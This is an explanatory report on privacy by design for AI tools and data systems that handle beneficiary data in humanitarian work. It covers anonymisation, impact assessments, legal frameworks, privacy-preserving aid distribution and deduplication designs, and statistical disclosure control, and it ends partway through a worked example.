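# Privacy by design for AI tools that handle beneficiary data in humanitarian and nonprofit work

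## Beneficiary data, AI tools and the meaning of privacy by design

Beneficiary data is information about people who receive or seek help from an aid agency or charity. A refugee register holds names, dates of birth, family ties and photographs, and often fingerprints or iris scans. The files of a women's shelter or a child protection team also record injuries, threats, diagnoses and the names of abusers. Surveys add income, debts, skipped meals, ethnicity and where a family sleeps. Privacy by design means building limits on the use of such data into a system from the start, rather than writing rules after the system is running.

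Some of these registers are very large. Nhando (2026), in *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sector's AI Governance Crisis*, reports that the register of the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, covers over 19 million people and includes 15.8 million facial photographs. The World Food Programme (WFP) holds records on more than 31 million people in 59 countries.

Aid organisations apply AI to this material in four main ways. Targeting models estimate how poor a household is from survey answers, satellite images or phone records, so an agency can choose whom to pay without visiting every home. Deduplication systems compare a new applicant's face, fingerprints or name with those already on the list to catch people who register twice. Chatbots answer questions about eligibility, asylum procedure or the nearest clinic. Language models summarise case notes and interviews, translate testimony, and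 sort open survey answers into themes, which researchers call coding. Alternatives Humanitaires' *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* (2026), which carries the views of the founders of the survey platform KoboToolbox, describes these last uses as already part of daily work. Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026) covers a use outside these four, the analysis of mobile phone data to flag mass displacement.

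Aid organisations are under pressure to use these tools largely because money is short. International Rescue Committee's *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis* reports that nearly 240 million people are affected by crises while aid budgets fall, and lists 20 of the organisation's projects that involve AI. Annan (2026) argues in *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* that humanitarians should be among the technology's strongest advocates, provided that it comes with evidence, oversight and strict safeguards. The safeguards have to cover mistakes as well as leaks, because a wrong poverty score can produce an exclusion error, in which a person who qualifies for aid doesn't receive it.

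### What sets this data apart

Much of ordinary privacy practice relies on consent, which *Glossary of defined terms and abbreviations* (Marelli, 2024) defines as freely given, specific and informed. Marelli edits the data protection handbook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), on which much of the sector's other guidance draws. A mother who must register to get food cannot consent freely, because she would go without food if she refused, whatever the form says. Her consent is also not informed when an AI tool passes her answers through several companies in several countries, a route that the registration clerk probably could not describe either.

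Agencies can rely on legal grounds other than consent. The United Nations (2024) data protection policy for its Secretariat lists seven grounds, including consent, the vital interests of the person and the need to carry out a mandate from intergovernmental bodies. Agencies still owe people an explanation and a chance to object, though someone who lives on rations is badly placed to object. Marelli (2024), in *Basic principles of data protection*, accepts that agencies may explain later, or through a public notice, where explaining to each person first would seriously delay aid. This moves the judgement of risk from the person to the organisation. Design matters so much here mainly because the people in the records have almost no control over any other protection.

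The second difference is the harm that exposure can cause. In one of Marelli's illustrations, an organisation publishes aerial images and a head count of people fleeing violence, and an armed group uses them to find and attack the column, even though the images name nobody. The UN Secretariat policy has a separate category for "non-personal data in a sensitive context" and applies its principles to that category as far as they fit. A plain list of names may be harmless in one district and get people killed in the next, which is why the ICRC handbook does not set a fixed list of sensitive categories for humanitarian work. In a real case outside aid, a leaked database from an Australian Covid-19 check-in system revealed the locations of domestic violence shelters.

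AI widens the problem because a model can infer personal details that nobody wrote down. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues built a statistical model that, given only the Facebook likes of one gay man and one straight man, could tell them apart 88% of the time. In a country that imprisons gay men, even data as trivial as likes would be sensitive.

Security engineers call anyone who might misuse the data an adversary, and they design against a particular one because adversaries differ in what they already have. A government has civil registers, SIM card registrations and border records, and it can order a local charity to hand over its files. It may want to deport, detain or conscript people. An armed group has informers and checkpoint lists, and can take a laptop at gunpoint. Criminals and hackers break in over the network, as in the June 2026 attack on WFP's records of people in Gaza.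 A violent husband or a trafficker knows his victim's age, children and home village, and lacks only her current address. Some adversaries have legitimate access, such as an employee who sells a list, a partner organisation, or a software company that wants the data for its own products.

A protection that stops one of these threats may do nothing against another. Encrypting a database stops a thief who steals the disk, but a bribed employee can still read everything their job gives them access to. Deleting names may stop a casual reader from identifying people, but it is unlikely to stop a ministry that can match the records against a population register.

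### One household record, four terms

The fictional record below shows what the basic terms mean. A caseworker interviews the head of a displaced household, and the agency then makes two altered copies of the record.

| Field | As recorded | Pseudonymised copy | Coarsened copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Amina Daro | Code H-2087 | removed |
| Registration number | 554-190-32 | removed | removed |
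| Phone number | 0700 555 142 | removed | removed |
| Sex and age | Woman, 34 | Woman, 34 | Woman, 30–39 |
| Place | Block C, Sarel camp | Block C, Sarel camp | Northern district |
| First language | Tavi | Tavi | removed |
| Household size | 9 | 9 | 7 or more |
| Income last month | None | None | None |
| Caseworker's note | Husband detained at Karo checkpoint in March | Husband detained at Karo checkpoint in March | removed |

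The name, registration number and phone number are direct identifiers because each identifies one person by itself. Sex, age, place, language and household size are quasi-identifiers, which can identify a person when combined. Statisticians also call them key variables. Marelli (2024), in *Data Protection Impact Assessments (DPIAs)*, warns that almost any variable can become a quasi-identifier, depending on the setting.

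Pseudonymisation replaces direct identifiers with a code that someone with the key, or with other data, can reverse. The agency keeps a separate, locked table that links H-2087 to Amina Daro, so it can still follow her case over time. Anyone without the key has to identify her from the quasi-identifiers, which may not take long. Suppose 40 of the 1,200 households in Sarel camp speak Tavi, three of those have nine members, and one of the three is headed by a 34-year-old woman. A camp official with a ration list could name her in minutes. The men who run the Karo checkpoint need even less information, since they know whom they detained in March. Linking a stripped record back to a person in this way is called re-identification. Marelli writes that sharing registration numbers instead of names is good practice but is not anonymisation.

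Anonymisation changes the data so that people can no longer reasonably be identified from it. The coarsened copy may meet that standard. If 210 households in the table are headed by a woman in her thirties, have seven or more members and live in the Northern district, an outsider who knows Amina cannot tell which row is hers. If only two households fit, the outsider has an even chance of guessing right. And if all 210 report no income, the outsider learns that Amina reported none without finding her row. Nobody can judge anonymity from a single record, because it depends on the other rows and on what other information the outsider has.

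Definitions of anonymous data differ in strictness. The ICRC handbook calls for full and irreversible anonymisation, but it also sets a looser standard, probably the only workable one, under which organisations should treat data as personal if re-identification is reasonably likely. The United Nations policy bases the test on the means someone is likely to use to re-identify people, including expertise, time and data already available. This test is demanding if that someone could be a hostile state. The same table could count as anonymous when held by a university and as personal data when held by an interior ministry.

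Coarsening the data also reduces its utility, meaning how well the protected data still serves its purpose. Without the language column, analysts can't find out whether Tavi speakers go hungry more often than their neighbours, so the loss affects a minority that may need the attention.

### From principles to technical limits

Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada, developed the idea of privacy by design in the 1990s and later condensed it into seven principles. Under these principles, designers should prevent privacy harms instead of repairing them. Privacy should be the default, so that people keep it without having to do anything. It should be built into the system's architecture, and protecting it should not reduce what the system can do. Security should cover the data's whole life, from collection to deletion. Outsiders should be able to check how the system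 works, and the interests of the individual should come first.

The principles have lasted well as a statement of attitude, but they are thin as an engineering method. Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz objected in 2011 that they leave open how a designer would apply them. The fourth principle is also contentious. Cavoukian rejects the idea that privacy and function must trade off, while Marelli holds that adding confidentiality to a data set always reduces its utility. Both can be right at different stages. An agency loses nothing by never collecting fingerprints it has no use for, but blurring a data set that already exists makes it less useful, as the missing language column shows.

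Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, made privacy by design a legal duty in 2018. Whoever decides why and how to process personal data must put suitable technical and organisational measures in place, such as pseudonymisation, when planning the system and when running it. By default, the system may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose, which limits how much is collected, how far it is used, how long it is stored and who can access it. The duty is qualified, because the organisation may weigh the state of the art, the cost and the risk to people. It falls on the organisation using a tool and not directly on the company that made it, so charities that buy finished software answer for design choices they did not make.

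The ICRC handbook sets a harder standard, purpose limitation by technical means. Under this standard, the system as a whole should be usable only for its stated purpose, even if the people running it intend harm. A vendor's contractual promise not to look at case files does not meet it, but a design in which the vendor never receives readable files would come much closer.

The handbook's worked example is DP3T, a Covid-19 contact-tracing protocol. Each phone broadcasts a random number over Bluetooth and replaces it about every 15 minutes. Nearby phones store these numbers. When someone tests positive, a health authority authorises that person's phone to upload the numbers it sent during the contagious days, and the server publishes them. Every other phone downloads the list, checks it against the numbers it has stored, and warns its owner if the contact was close and long enough. The server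 never learns who met whom, so officials cannot obtain that information from it. The German app Luca, by contrast, gathered visitors' names and phone numbers for the health authorities, and police obtained visitor data from it despite its protections.

Even DP3T leaks some information. For speed, its designers linked all the numbers that an infected person's phone sent on the same day, so someone with enough Bluetooth receivers could follow that person's movements. A user who met only one person that week and receives a warning will also know who was ill. No design could remove this second risk, because the system's purpose is to warn contacts. The handbook's method separates unavoidable risks like this from those the design can block. The evaluator fixes a narrow purpose, lists the risks, and asks whether that purpose makes each one unavoidable.

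General-purpose AI is hard to reconcile with such a standard. A fingerprint matcher can be limited to returning "already registered" or "new", but a language model with access to case files will process almost any request about them, from a summary of needs to a list of everyone who mentions a militia. Limits therefore have to be set outside the model, on what text reaches it, who may query it and what the provider keeps.

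### Purpose limitation and data minimisation

Purpose limitation, one of two older rules of data protection law that underlie privacy by design, forbids an organisation from using data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. According to Marelli, compatibility depends on the link between the two purposes, the circumstances of collection and what people could expect, the nature of the data, the consequences for those people, and the safeguards. Data collected to provide food and shelter may also be used to plan medical services for the same displaced people, but using it to plan next year's budget is incompatible unless the agency first aggregates or anonymises it. If a family gave details to trace a missing relative, using them to ask the authorities to investigate a crime may also be incompatible, because the request could harm the family.

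AI projects often make the rule harder to apply because they start from data that an agency already has. If a caseworker uses a secure tool to summarise Amina Daro's file in order to help her, the purpose stays the same, but it changes if the vendor keeps the file to improve its model. She may have expected the agency to share her story with a doctor, but she is unlikely to have expected a software company to train a model on it, and she gains little from that use.

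The pressure to add purposes continues after a system is running. An agency that builds a fingerprint check to prevent double registration can expect proposals to use it to monitor what people do with their aid. Each proposal may be reasonable alone, but together they can require so much central data that no technical limit remains possible, and the people in the register must again rely on promises.

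Data minimisation requires an organisation to collect and keep only the data it needs for its purpose. Marelli points to needs assessments with several hundred fields, many of which nobody may ever use, and asks staff to separate what is "nice to know" from what they must know. Staff can collect more in the first days of an emergency, when nobody can say whether cholera will follow a flood and going back to ask again may be dangerous or impossible. If sanitation recovers and the disease never comes, the answers to the health questions no longer serve their purpose and the agency may need to delete them. Each category of data should have a retention period from the start, and deletion has to reach every copy, including those that partners hold and any text pasted into a chatbot.

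Machine learning makes data minimisation harder, because models usually improve with more data and developers rarely know in advance which fields will help. Limiting the number of fields also does not determine who can access the data. A contact-tracing system that keeps everyone's contacts on a central server may process much the same information in total as one that leaves them on people's phones, but the two differ in who can access it.

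### The impact assessment

A data protection impact assessment is a study of who could be harmed through a project's data and how to prevent that harm. It should start before the project does. Suppose an agency wants a language model to summarise case notes like Amina Daro's. Following the steps in Marelli's guide, the agency first decides whether the risk warrants a full assessment, then forms a team that includes its data protection officer and people who know the casework. The team maps which notes go in, which company's servers process them, who sees the summaries, and how long each party keeps the data. It also consults those with a stake in the outcome, ideally including some of the people in the files.

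Next the team looks for risks, which exist only where a threat meets a vulnerability. For example, the threat might be a militia that wants names, and the vulnerability a provider that stores every prompt for 30 days in a country where the militia has friends in government. The team rates each risk by severity and likelihood, then looks for remedies, such as stripping names before the text leaves the office, running the model on the agency's own machines, or leaving out the most dangerous files. It writes up its recommendations, an expert reviews whether the agency has carried them out, and the team reopens the assessment when the project changes. Projects that use AI tools could change often, because vendors add features through routine updates.

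Likelihood is hard to estimate because aid agencies document few incidents. A team may find no record of the harm it fears and conclude that the risk is small. Marelli argues that the team should instead treat the risk as high when the possible harm is severe and nobody can estimate its probability. This precautionary rule can block useful projects on little evidence, but it is still the better default in a conflict zone because the agency benefits from the tool while other people are harmed if it makes a mistake.

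Organisations differ on when an assessment is compulsory. UNHCR's *Data protection impact assessment* requires one where the collection, processing or transfer of data is likely to be large, repeated or structural, and the process ends with a report and a public summary. Under the United Nations policy, any use of AI to process the data it covers triggers an assessment, however small the project, and the assessment can lead to a decision not to process the data. But the official who carries out the assessment, normally the head of the department concerned, also decides what to do about it. Consulting the chief data protection officer is optional, so unless that officer steps in, a manager who wants the tool is in effect reviewing their own proposal.

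### Which rules bind whom

Charities and other non-governmental organisations come under national law, often the law of several countries at once. The GDPR, for example, applies to an organisation established in Paris even when it works in Chad. An organisation's own policies and its contracts with donors add other duties. National law may allow people to complain to a regulator, but it can also allow a hostile government to demand a list of beneficiaries.

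UN agencies and some other international bodies have legal immunities that put them outside the jurisdiction of the countries where they work, so they write their own rules. The United Nations' *Principles on Personal Data Protection and Privacy*, adopted in 2018, set a common framework for the UN system. UNHCR, for example, has its own policy within that framework. The UN Secretariat's policy of March 2024 requires its own departments to embed technical safeguards in every system that processes personal data. Possible safeguards mentioned in the policy are anonymisation, pseudonymisation, encryption and differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what is released.

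Immunity can protect a register from a government that wants it, but it also leaves the people in the register without an outside judge. The Secretariat's own process offers almost no remedy to a displaced person with a borrowed phone. Someone who wants their data deleted must show that the request is well founded, and the department may refuse if complying would be too onerous. In most cases the person then has 30 days to ask for a review by a committee of UN staff. The committee makes a recommendation, and an under-secretary-general decides.

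Guidance for the sector as a whole is even less binding. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC) is a forum in which UN bodies and other aid organisations coordinate their work. Its revised guidance, *Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (2023), calls for data protection by design and by default, but its principles are not a compliance standard, and the law or an organisation's internal policy overrides them where they conflict. The UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, updated its own guidelines in January 2025 to match the IASC text and the Secretariat policy. These guidelines are a minimum standard for OCHA's staff and also cover data that other organisations manage in activities OCHA coordinates, such as joint needs assessments. OCHA counts 21 countries where humanitarians have adopted at least one of the IASC's recommended actions since 2021. The most common is an information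 sharing protocol, which sets out how sensitive each type of data is and how organisations may share it.

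## Registering people and distributing aid with less data

Policies and sharing protocols protect people only if staff and partners follow them. The ICRC handbook's standard is that a system can serve only its stated purpose. To meet it, the designer works out what each party must learn and builds the system so that no party can learn anything else. Sometimes nobody knows how to build such a system, or it would run too slowly to use. The agency then has to accept the extra risk or drop the project.

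The way an organization words its purpose largely determines how much data it can justify collecting. "Give each eligible household its ration once a month, and show donors that it arrived" justifies far less than "manage aid distribution", which could cover almost anything. Whoever decides eligibility still has to learn a good deal about each family. But the people handing out rice need to know only how many sacks to give and whether the household has already collected this month, and an auditor needs only a total. Many digital systems identify everyone anyway, because the easiest way to stop a second claim is to look the claimant up in a log.

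### A ration card without a name

*Not Yet Another Digital ID* (Wang, Lueks and colleagues, 2023) presents a distribution system based on this division of knowledge. The team built it after more than a year of weekly meetings with the ICRC's data protection office. The ICRC told them that most distribution still relied on paper. Staff can't quickly search a paper list of more than a few hundred names, and anyone who takes the list gets every name on it. Paper vouchers avoid the list but are easy to fake. The replacement had to work offline on cheap hardware, in programmes that occasionally exceed 300,000 households a year. It also had to let more than one family member collect aid, since people fall ill and lose cards.

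Suppose Amina Daro, the head of a household of nine, comes to register. Staff interview her, check what she says with community elders and set her entitlement at nine sacks a month. They give her a smart card with a tamper-resistant chip and load it with her entitlement, a random number that staff can later use to block the card, and a signing key that is the same on every card in the programme. The card then generates a random household secret. If her son needs a card too, the system copies the secret from her card to his. Wang and colleagues recommend allowing this only before distribution begins, and only after she has proved that the card is hers.

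On collection day the distribution station sends the card the number of the current round and the list of blocked cards. The card stops if it is on the list, or if it has already answered for this round or a later one. Otherwise it computes a tag:

tag = F(household secret, round number)

F is a pseudorandom function. It always gives the same output for the same inputs, but its outputs look random to anyone without the secret. In round 7, Amina's card and her son's card produce the same tag. If he arrives after her, the station finds the tag in its records, and staff refuse the second claim without finding out who made it. In round 8, both cards produce a new tag that nobody can connect to the old one.

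The card also sends the entitlement and signs the record. Because every card signs with the same key, the signature proves that a genuine card was used but doesn't reveal which one.

Auditors need proof that the sacks went to registered households, and for this the card adds a commitment, a number that locks in the entitlement without showing it. If m is the entitlement and r a random number that the card picks, the commitment is

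C = g^m × h^r

where g and h are fixed public values. The random r hides m, and nobody can feasibly find a different m that fits the same C. Multiplying commitments adds their exponents. If three households collect nine, five and four sacks, the product of their commitments is a commitment to 18. The station gives the auditor the signed commitments, the tags, the total of 18 and the sum of the three random numbers. The auditor checks the signatures, confirms that no tag appears twice, multiplies the commitments and compares the total with what left the warehouse. Staff who sold sacks on the side have no signed records to cover them. Torn sacks and emergency handouts also leave gaps, which staff have to explain by hand as they do now.

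In laboratory tests on a commercially available smart card, collecting aid took less than five seconds with 512 households on the blocklist. Reading the list took most of that time.

Wang and colleagues also built a smartphone version. The station cannot rely on a signature from a phone, because the owner can change the phone's software. The phone instead sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It proves that the registration station approved this household, that nobody has blocked it and that the tag is correct. The phone version saves the cost of cards but adds a wireless connection that others can observe. A mobile network operator could link a recipient's visits if the phone uses its network. QR codes on the screen leak much less but carry little data, so they suit only short blocklists.

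### What a thief would find

| What someone seizes | What they get | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Registration station | Whatever staff recorded to decide eligibility, including names, plus the key needed to forge claims | When and where anyone collected aid |
| Distribution station | The size of each claim and a tag that changes every round | Names, and in most cases any link between rounds |
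| Auditor's file | The total and the number of households | Each household's entitlement |
| One card | Perhaps one household's ration, until staff block the card | Other households' data |

The station can link some households' claims because it sees each entitlement unencrypted, and the proof of privacy covers only households with equal entitlements. If Amina's is the only household that draws nine sacks, anyone with the station's records can follow her claims from month to month. An agency could reduce this risk by using a few standard ration sizes. A card also cannot stop a militia from watching the gate to see who leaves with rice.

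The system protects people least at registration. A hostile authority that seizes the registration computer learns who is in the programme, which may be all it wants. The agency can delete interview notes once it has decided on eligibility, but it must keep a link between households and blocking numbers to cancel lost cards. The ICRC usually runs registration itself or leaves it to trusted local parties. To protect the files, it relies on its legal immunity, which a small charity does not have. The system also depends on honest registrars, because one who enrols invented families gives them valid cards, and claims made with those cards will pass every audit.

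A family that loses a card can use its other one. If the family had only one card, staff block it and issue a replacement. Copied cards share a blocking number, so cancelling a stolen card also cancels the rest of the household's cards, and the family has to replace them all. Agencies with several distribution sites must exchange tags between sites, over the internet or on a USB stick, or assign each household to one site.

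Recipients also give their cards to other people, sometimes under pressure. The card could store its owner's fingerprint and check it on the chip, which would stop most borrowing and require no central database. It would not help a woman who collects her sacks in person and is then forced to hand them over outside the distribution site.

### Letting families choose what they buy

Fixed packages suit the first weeks of an emergency. Later, the ICRC often prefers to give households a budget to spend in local shops. The token system cannot support this because it works only if a household takes everything at once. With a budget, two cards have to share a balance although they cannot communicate with each other. An ordinary bank account would solve the problem, but banks have to collect information on customers and check them against government lists.

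*A Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Digital Wallet for Humanitarian Aid Distribution* (Luvison, Chatel and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that keeps households' balances in an encrypted table that all the shops can access but only the cards can read. In the simplest version, a card downloads the whole table, changes its own row, encrypts everything again and sends it back, because the shopkeeper could recognise the household by its row number if the card fetched only that row. The shopkeeper learns only that the customer is genuine and has enough money, while the agency learns what it owes each shop.

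This privacy slows purchases. A purchase takes under 10 seconds with up to 2,000 households in the table and just under 20 seconds with about 8,000. A more complex layout that avoids moving the whole table is faster above roughly 35,000 households. It keeps purchases under a minute, but Luvison and colleagues say programmes of that size would need faster cards. They also found an attack that the wallet can discourage but not prevent. A dishonest shopkeeper can restore an old copy of the table and test whether a second card can spend money that has already been spent, which reveals whether the two cards belong to the same family. If the second card has already received a newer copy, it records the violation and stops working, so the shopkeeper risks losing the agency's business.

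### Janus: has this person registered before?

A household secret can be used to detect a family that collects aid twice, but not one that registers twice. If Amina registers again under another name, she gets a second card with a new secret, and the two cards' tags won't match. EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues (2023) worked with the ICRC again on this problem in *Janus*. Many people who flee have lost their identity papers or never had any. Village leaders can judge who is in need, but they can't remember everyone who registered over several months.

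Faces, fingerprints and irises are almost always available. ICRC policy prefers to keep biometric data on a device the person carries, such as a card, but someone who wants to register twice can leave the first card at home. The agency therefore has to hold some data itself. Janus aims to store that data in a form that can be used only to check whether a person is already in the programme.

Biometric software turns a scan into a template, a list of numbers that describes the finger, eye or face. Neural networks now produce many of these templates. Two scans of the same finger never agree exactly, so the software measures how far apart two templates are and reports a match if the distance is below a threshold. A check for double registration compares the newcomer's template with that of every person already on the list.

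Janus divides this work between a registration station near the recipients and a second office, called the biometric provider, which could be the ICRC's headquarters in Switzerland. Staff at the station scan Amina's fingers, the two offices jointly compute the answer, and the station receives either "already registered" or "new". If she is new, the system adds her template in protected form. Either way, staff delete the scan. Janus relies on them to do this because the station has the scan in readable form.

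EdalatNejad and colleagues built three variants that protect the templates in different ways. One uses secret sharing. If a template begins 1011, the system draws random digits, say 0110, and combines the two so that each digit is 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, which gives 1101. One office keeps 0110 and the other keeps 1101. Either string alone is random, so even a future computer couldn't learn anything about the template from it. To compare templates, the offices run a garbled circuit, a protocol in which two parties compute a result from their combined data without showing each other that data.

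Another variant uses homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The station stores encrypted templates to which only the provider has the key, and calculates the distances without being able to read them. A short garbled circuit then compares the distances with the threshold. The fastest variant keeps the templates in a sealed area of an Intel processor, which compares them in readable form but releases only the answer. The provider has to approve each request but doesn't see the scan.

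| Variant | People on the list | Check with two irises | Check with four fingerprints | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing | 1,000 | 39 s, 0.93 GiB sent | 52 s, 2.36 GiB sent | Ordinary computers, very fast connection |
| Homomorphic encryption | 8,000 | 40 s, 56 MiB sent | 4.4 s, 155 MiB sent | Ordinary computers, good connection |
| Sealed processor | 8,000 | Under 0.05 s, under 1 KiB sent | Under 0.05 s, under 1 KiB sent | Processor with Intel's SGX feature |

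EdalatNejad and colleagues recommend homomorphic encryption for large programmes. They don't expect the sealed processor to keep data safe for the 20 to 30 years that biometrics require, since researchers have already extracted secrets from such chips. But the times in the table appear to include only computation. On a 10-megabit connection, sending 155 MiB would add about two minutes per person, and sending 2.36 GiB would add more than half an hour. In a camp with a poor signal, the variant with the weakest protection may be the only one that works.

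### False matches

The error rate is nearly the same in all three variants, because each performs almost the same comparison as ordinary biometric software. EdalatNejad and colleagues calculated it instead of measuring it, and ran their speed tests on random data so as not to collect anyone's biometrics. If one comparison wrongly reports a match with probability p, and N people are on the list, the chance that a newcomer matches somebody by mistake is

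1 − (1 − p)^N

A scanner with p at 0.01% is accurate enough to unlock a phone, but with 10,000 people on the list it would turn away 63% of honest applicants.

Janus deals with this by requiring several body parts to match at once. If one finger matches wrongly 1% of the time, all four fingers will match wrongly once in 100 million comparisons, and the newcomer's risk falls to about 1 in 10,000. Two irises at 0.01% each give the same result. By this formula, a programme would probably wrongly flag at most one person as it grows to 10,000 people. A programme that grows to 100,000 would wrongly flag about 50, because both the number of applicants and the length of the list increase. These figures assume errors are independent. A dirty scanner or hands worn by farm work could spoil all four fingerprints together, so the real error rate may be higher.

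The stricter rule also lets more people register twice, since one bad reading out of four is enough to hide a duplicate. EdalatNejad and colleagues accept this because they consider it worse to wrongly exclude a family, which a false match can leave without food, than to give out an extra ration.

Staff make the final decision in Janus, but the system gives them only a single answer. It doesn't show them which record matched. This protects the other people on the list, but it also makes mistakes hard to correct, because staff can't compare photographs or ask about a village. A woman whom the system wrongly flags has to rely on some other process, such as elders who will vouch for her.

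### Who can make Janus answer

The designers had Afghanistan in mind, where the Taliban obtained biometric devices in 2021. Someone who steals the station's computer gets random digits, encrypted templates or a sealed chip, depending on the variant. They cannot run a check without the provider, and headquarters can cut the connection. Until headquarters notices and does so, captors could press a detainee's fingers onto the scanner and learn whether he is in the programme.

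A thief who breaks into the provider gets half of each template, or a key without the data it decrypts. A thief with both offices' data could rebuild the templates, so the offices can refresh their halves and keys regularly to prevent pieces stolen at different times from being combined. However, both offices belong to the same organisation, and the cryptography doesn't stop its leadership from ordering them to combine their data. EdalatNejad and colleagues point to separate sites, separate computer systems and legal immunity as safeguards. A charity with a single office would have to find a partner that it trusts and that its adversaries can't reach.

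### Finding duplicates between agencies without biometrics

People also register with several agencies at once, by accident or on purpose. *xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026) cites estimates of such duplicates as high as 15%. Some agencies look for them by exchanging hashes, which are fixed-length codes computed from a name and date of birth. Hashes protect identities poorly, because anyone with the list can compute the code for a particular person and look for it, or try every likely name. Hashing also misses duplicates when a clerk spells a name differently, because one changed letter produces an unrelated code.

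xDup breaks each record into short runs of letters and converts them into a string of 511 bits, in such a way that similar records give similar strings. Two records count as a possible duplicate if their strings differ in no more than about 132 places. Each agency's field team splits its strings into random-looking halves, as in Janus, and sends them to computers at two different headquarters. These compare the halves jointly, and only the team that asked can read the result. A committee of the agencies then reviews each possible duplicate by hand.

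In a test on invented records, xDup missed 0.57% of duplicates and wrongly flagged 0.098% of new people as duplicates, or about two in a batch of 2,000. Those two people lose some privacy because the committee sees their details, but they also get a human check, which Janus makes difficult. A full run took three hours, compared with roughly 10 days for an earlier method.

xDup only works if people give their real names, which agencies try to ensure by asking elders. Rausch and colleagues also concede that an armed group which controls one field team could submit names one by one and see which of them other agencies have registered. Limits on the number of queries would slow this down, but any system that finds duplicates has the same weakness.

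### The case for a central register

UNHCR and WFP instead built their own large biometric systems. A conventional register stores each biometric template in readable form alongside a name and a case history.

Such a register has advantages, some of which benefit recipients. It controls fraud well because fingerprints are harder to share than cards and because, when two records match, investigators can open both to see what happened. It is also portable. A refugee who crosses a border with nothing can scan her hand to recover her name, family links and place in the queue, whereas Janus covers a single programme and cannot identify her. Lost cards are easy to replace, since a clerk can scan the owner, find the record and print a new card.

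The main objection is that anyone who obtains the register, whether by stealing it or through a government demand for a copy, can use the same scans to identify people. People can't change their fingerprints afterwards. Control of the data can also cause disputes. Wang and colleagues note that WFP clashed with the Houthi authorities in Yemen over biometrics.

In *Privacy in peril*, Bornstein and Hamdon (2025) criticise WFP's Building Blocks, which paid Syrian refugees in a Jordanian camp through a shared digital ledger and identified them by iris scan. They object that it was unclear what the system recorded, where, and who could see it, and that a history of purchases can reveal a person's habits. They recommend zero-knowledge proofs as a remedy, and both work for the Zcash Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency built on such proofs. Their point about purchase histories holds regardless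 of their affiliation, because timing and amounts can identify people in a small camp even without names.

Fraud control now looks like the weakest argument for a central register, since tokens and Janus can prevent most double claims without one. The strongest is portability, because none of these newer designs offers it. An agency that needs portability could keep a central record for people who move between countries and use tokens for everyday distribution. The central record would then at least hold no log of who collected what and where.

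All the measurements for the newer designs come from laboratory prototypes, and none of the four papers reports a trial with aid recipients. Luvison and colleagues cite a 2023 ICRC article on a "humanitarian token solution" for cash aid. This suggests that the ICRC wanted to take the idea further, but it doesn't show that the system was deployed. Nobody has yet shown how well the newer designs work with dust, broken readers, impatient queues and people who have never used a smart card, whereas central registers have been used in such conditions for years.

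### What AI tools lose

Several uses of AI depend on the history that these designs do not keep. Fraud models detect unusual patterns across a person's many transactions, and a targeting model could learn from which families recovered after six months of aid. The token system cannot connect one month's claims with the next, so neither kind of model would have anything to learn from. An analyst can see that 300 fewer households collected in May than in April, but not that the missing ones all come from the same valley, which might be the first sign that a checkpoint has closed the road.

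Adding a permanent household number to each claim would fix this but remove the protection, because the station's records would then show every family's movements. The handbook instead treats monitoring as a separate purpose with a separate system. An agency could interview a few hundred households about what they received, what they ate and how they travelled, and use those answers for its models. This costs more than reusing an existing log, and it may miss rare kinds of fraud. It also creates new personal records, but only for a few hundred families instead of everyone in the programme.

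## Removing identities from survey and registration tables

A household survey usually produces microdata, a table with one row per person or household. Other agencies request these tables to avoid asking the same families the same questions, and developers want them to train targeting models. Statistical disclosure control reduces the risk of re-identification that remains after an agency deletes the direct identifiers. An analyst measures how easily someone could identify people in the table, then coarsens, deletes or alters values until the risk is acceptable. Statistical offices have mainly used the method on census data.

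In aid work, much of the experience with removing identities from data comes from the Humanitarian Data Exchange (HDX), OCHA's open data platform. The Centre for Humanitarian Data, which runs HDX, reports that more than 200 organisations were sharing 20,000 data sets there by the end of 2025.

### From an imagined attacker to a percentage

The analyst first considers what an attacker might already know. A camp official may have a ration list. A neighbour may know that the woman next door is a widow with a disabled son, but not what she told the interviewer about her debts. The analyst treats any column an attacker could plausibly know as a quasi-identifier and usually leaves the others unchanged.

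This choice can matter more than any later step. The Humanitarian User Group tested its effect on an HDX table of 13,065 people from a 2015 study of displacement in Hargeisa, Somalia. An attacker who knew everyone's sex, district of origin, settlement, household size and exact age could expect to identify 57% of them, compared with 5% without the ages. Identifying one person often exposes the rest of the household, and a measure that accounts for this put the risk at 94% with ages and 21% without.

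The simplest measure of risk is k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every record shares its combination of quasi-identifiers with at least k−1 others. In a 3-anonymous table, an official who looks for Amina finds at least three rows that fit her.

This measure ignores everyone outside the table. If a survey reached one household in 50, a row that is unique in the table may have dozens of lookalikes in the camp, and an attacker can't tell which of them took part. The software therefore uses sampling weights, which state how many households each row represents, to estimate how many households in the population share a given combination. A row's individual risk is roughly one divided by that number. The global risk is the average over all n rows:

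global risk = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

The sum in brackets is the expected number of re-identifications if someone tried to identify every row. Lookalikes outside the table don't protect Amina from a neighbour who saw the interviewer enter her shelter. A registration table has no lookalikes outside it, because it includes everyone in the programme.

To lower the risk of re-identification, the analyst can reduce detail by grouping values into broader categories or deleting individual values. Alternatively, the analyst can alter values, for example by adding random amounts to incomes or swapping entries between rows, so that an attacker can't trust a match. Free-text fields need other methods. Finally, the analyst compares the treated table with the original to see what information users have lost.

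### Seven thousand households

The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Step-by-Step Guide to SDC using sdcMicro* applies all these steps to a practice table using sdcMicro, a free package for the statistical language R. The table has 7,005 household records and 70 columns. The guide treats seven columns as quasi-identifiers: the district, the number of household members, and the head of household's age, gender, marital status, disability status and ethnolinguistic group.

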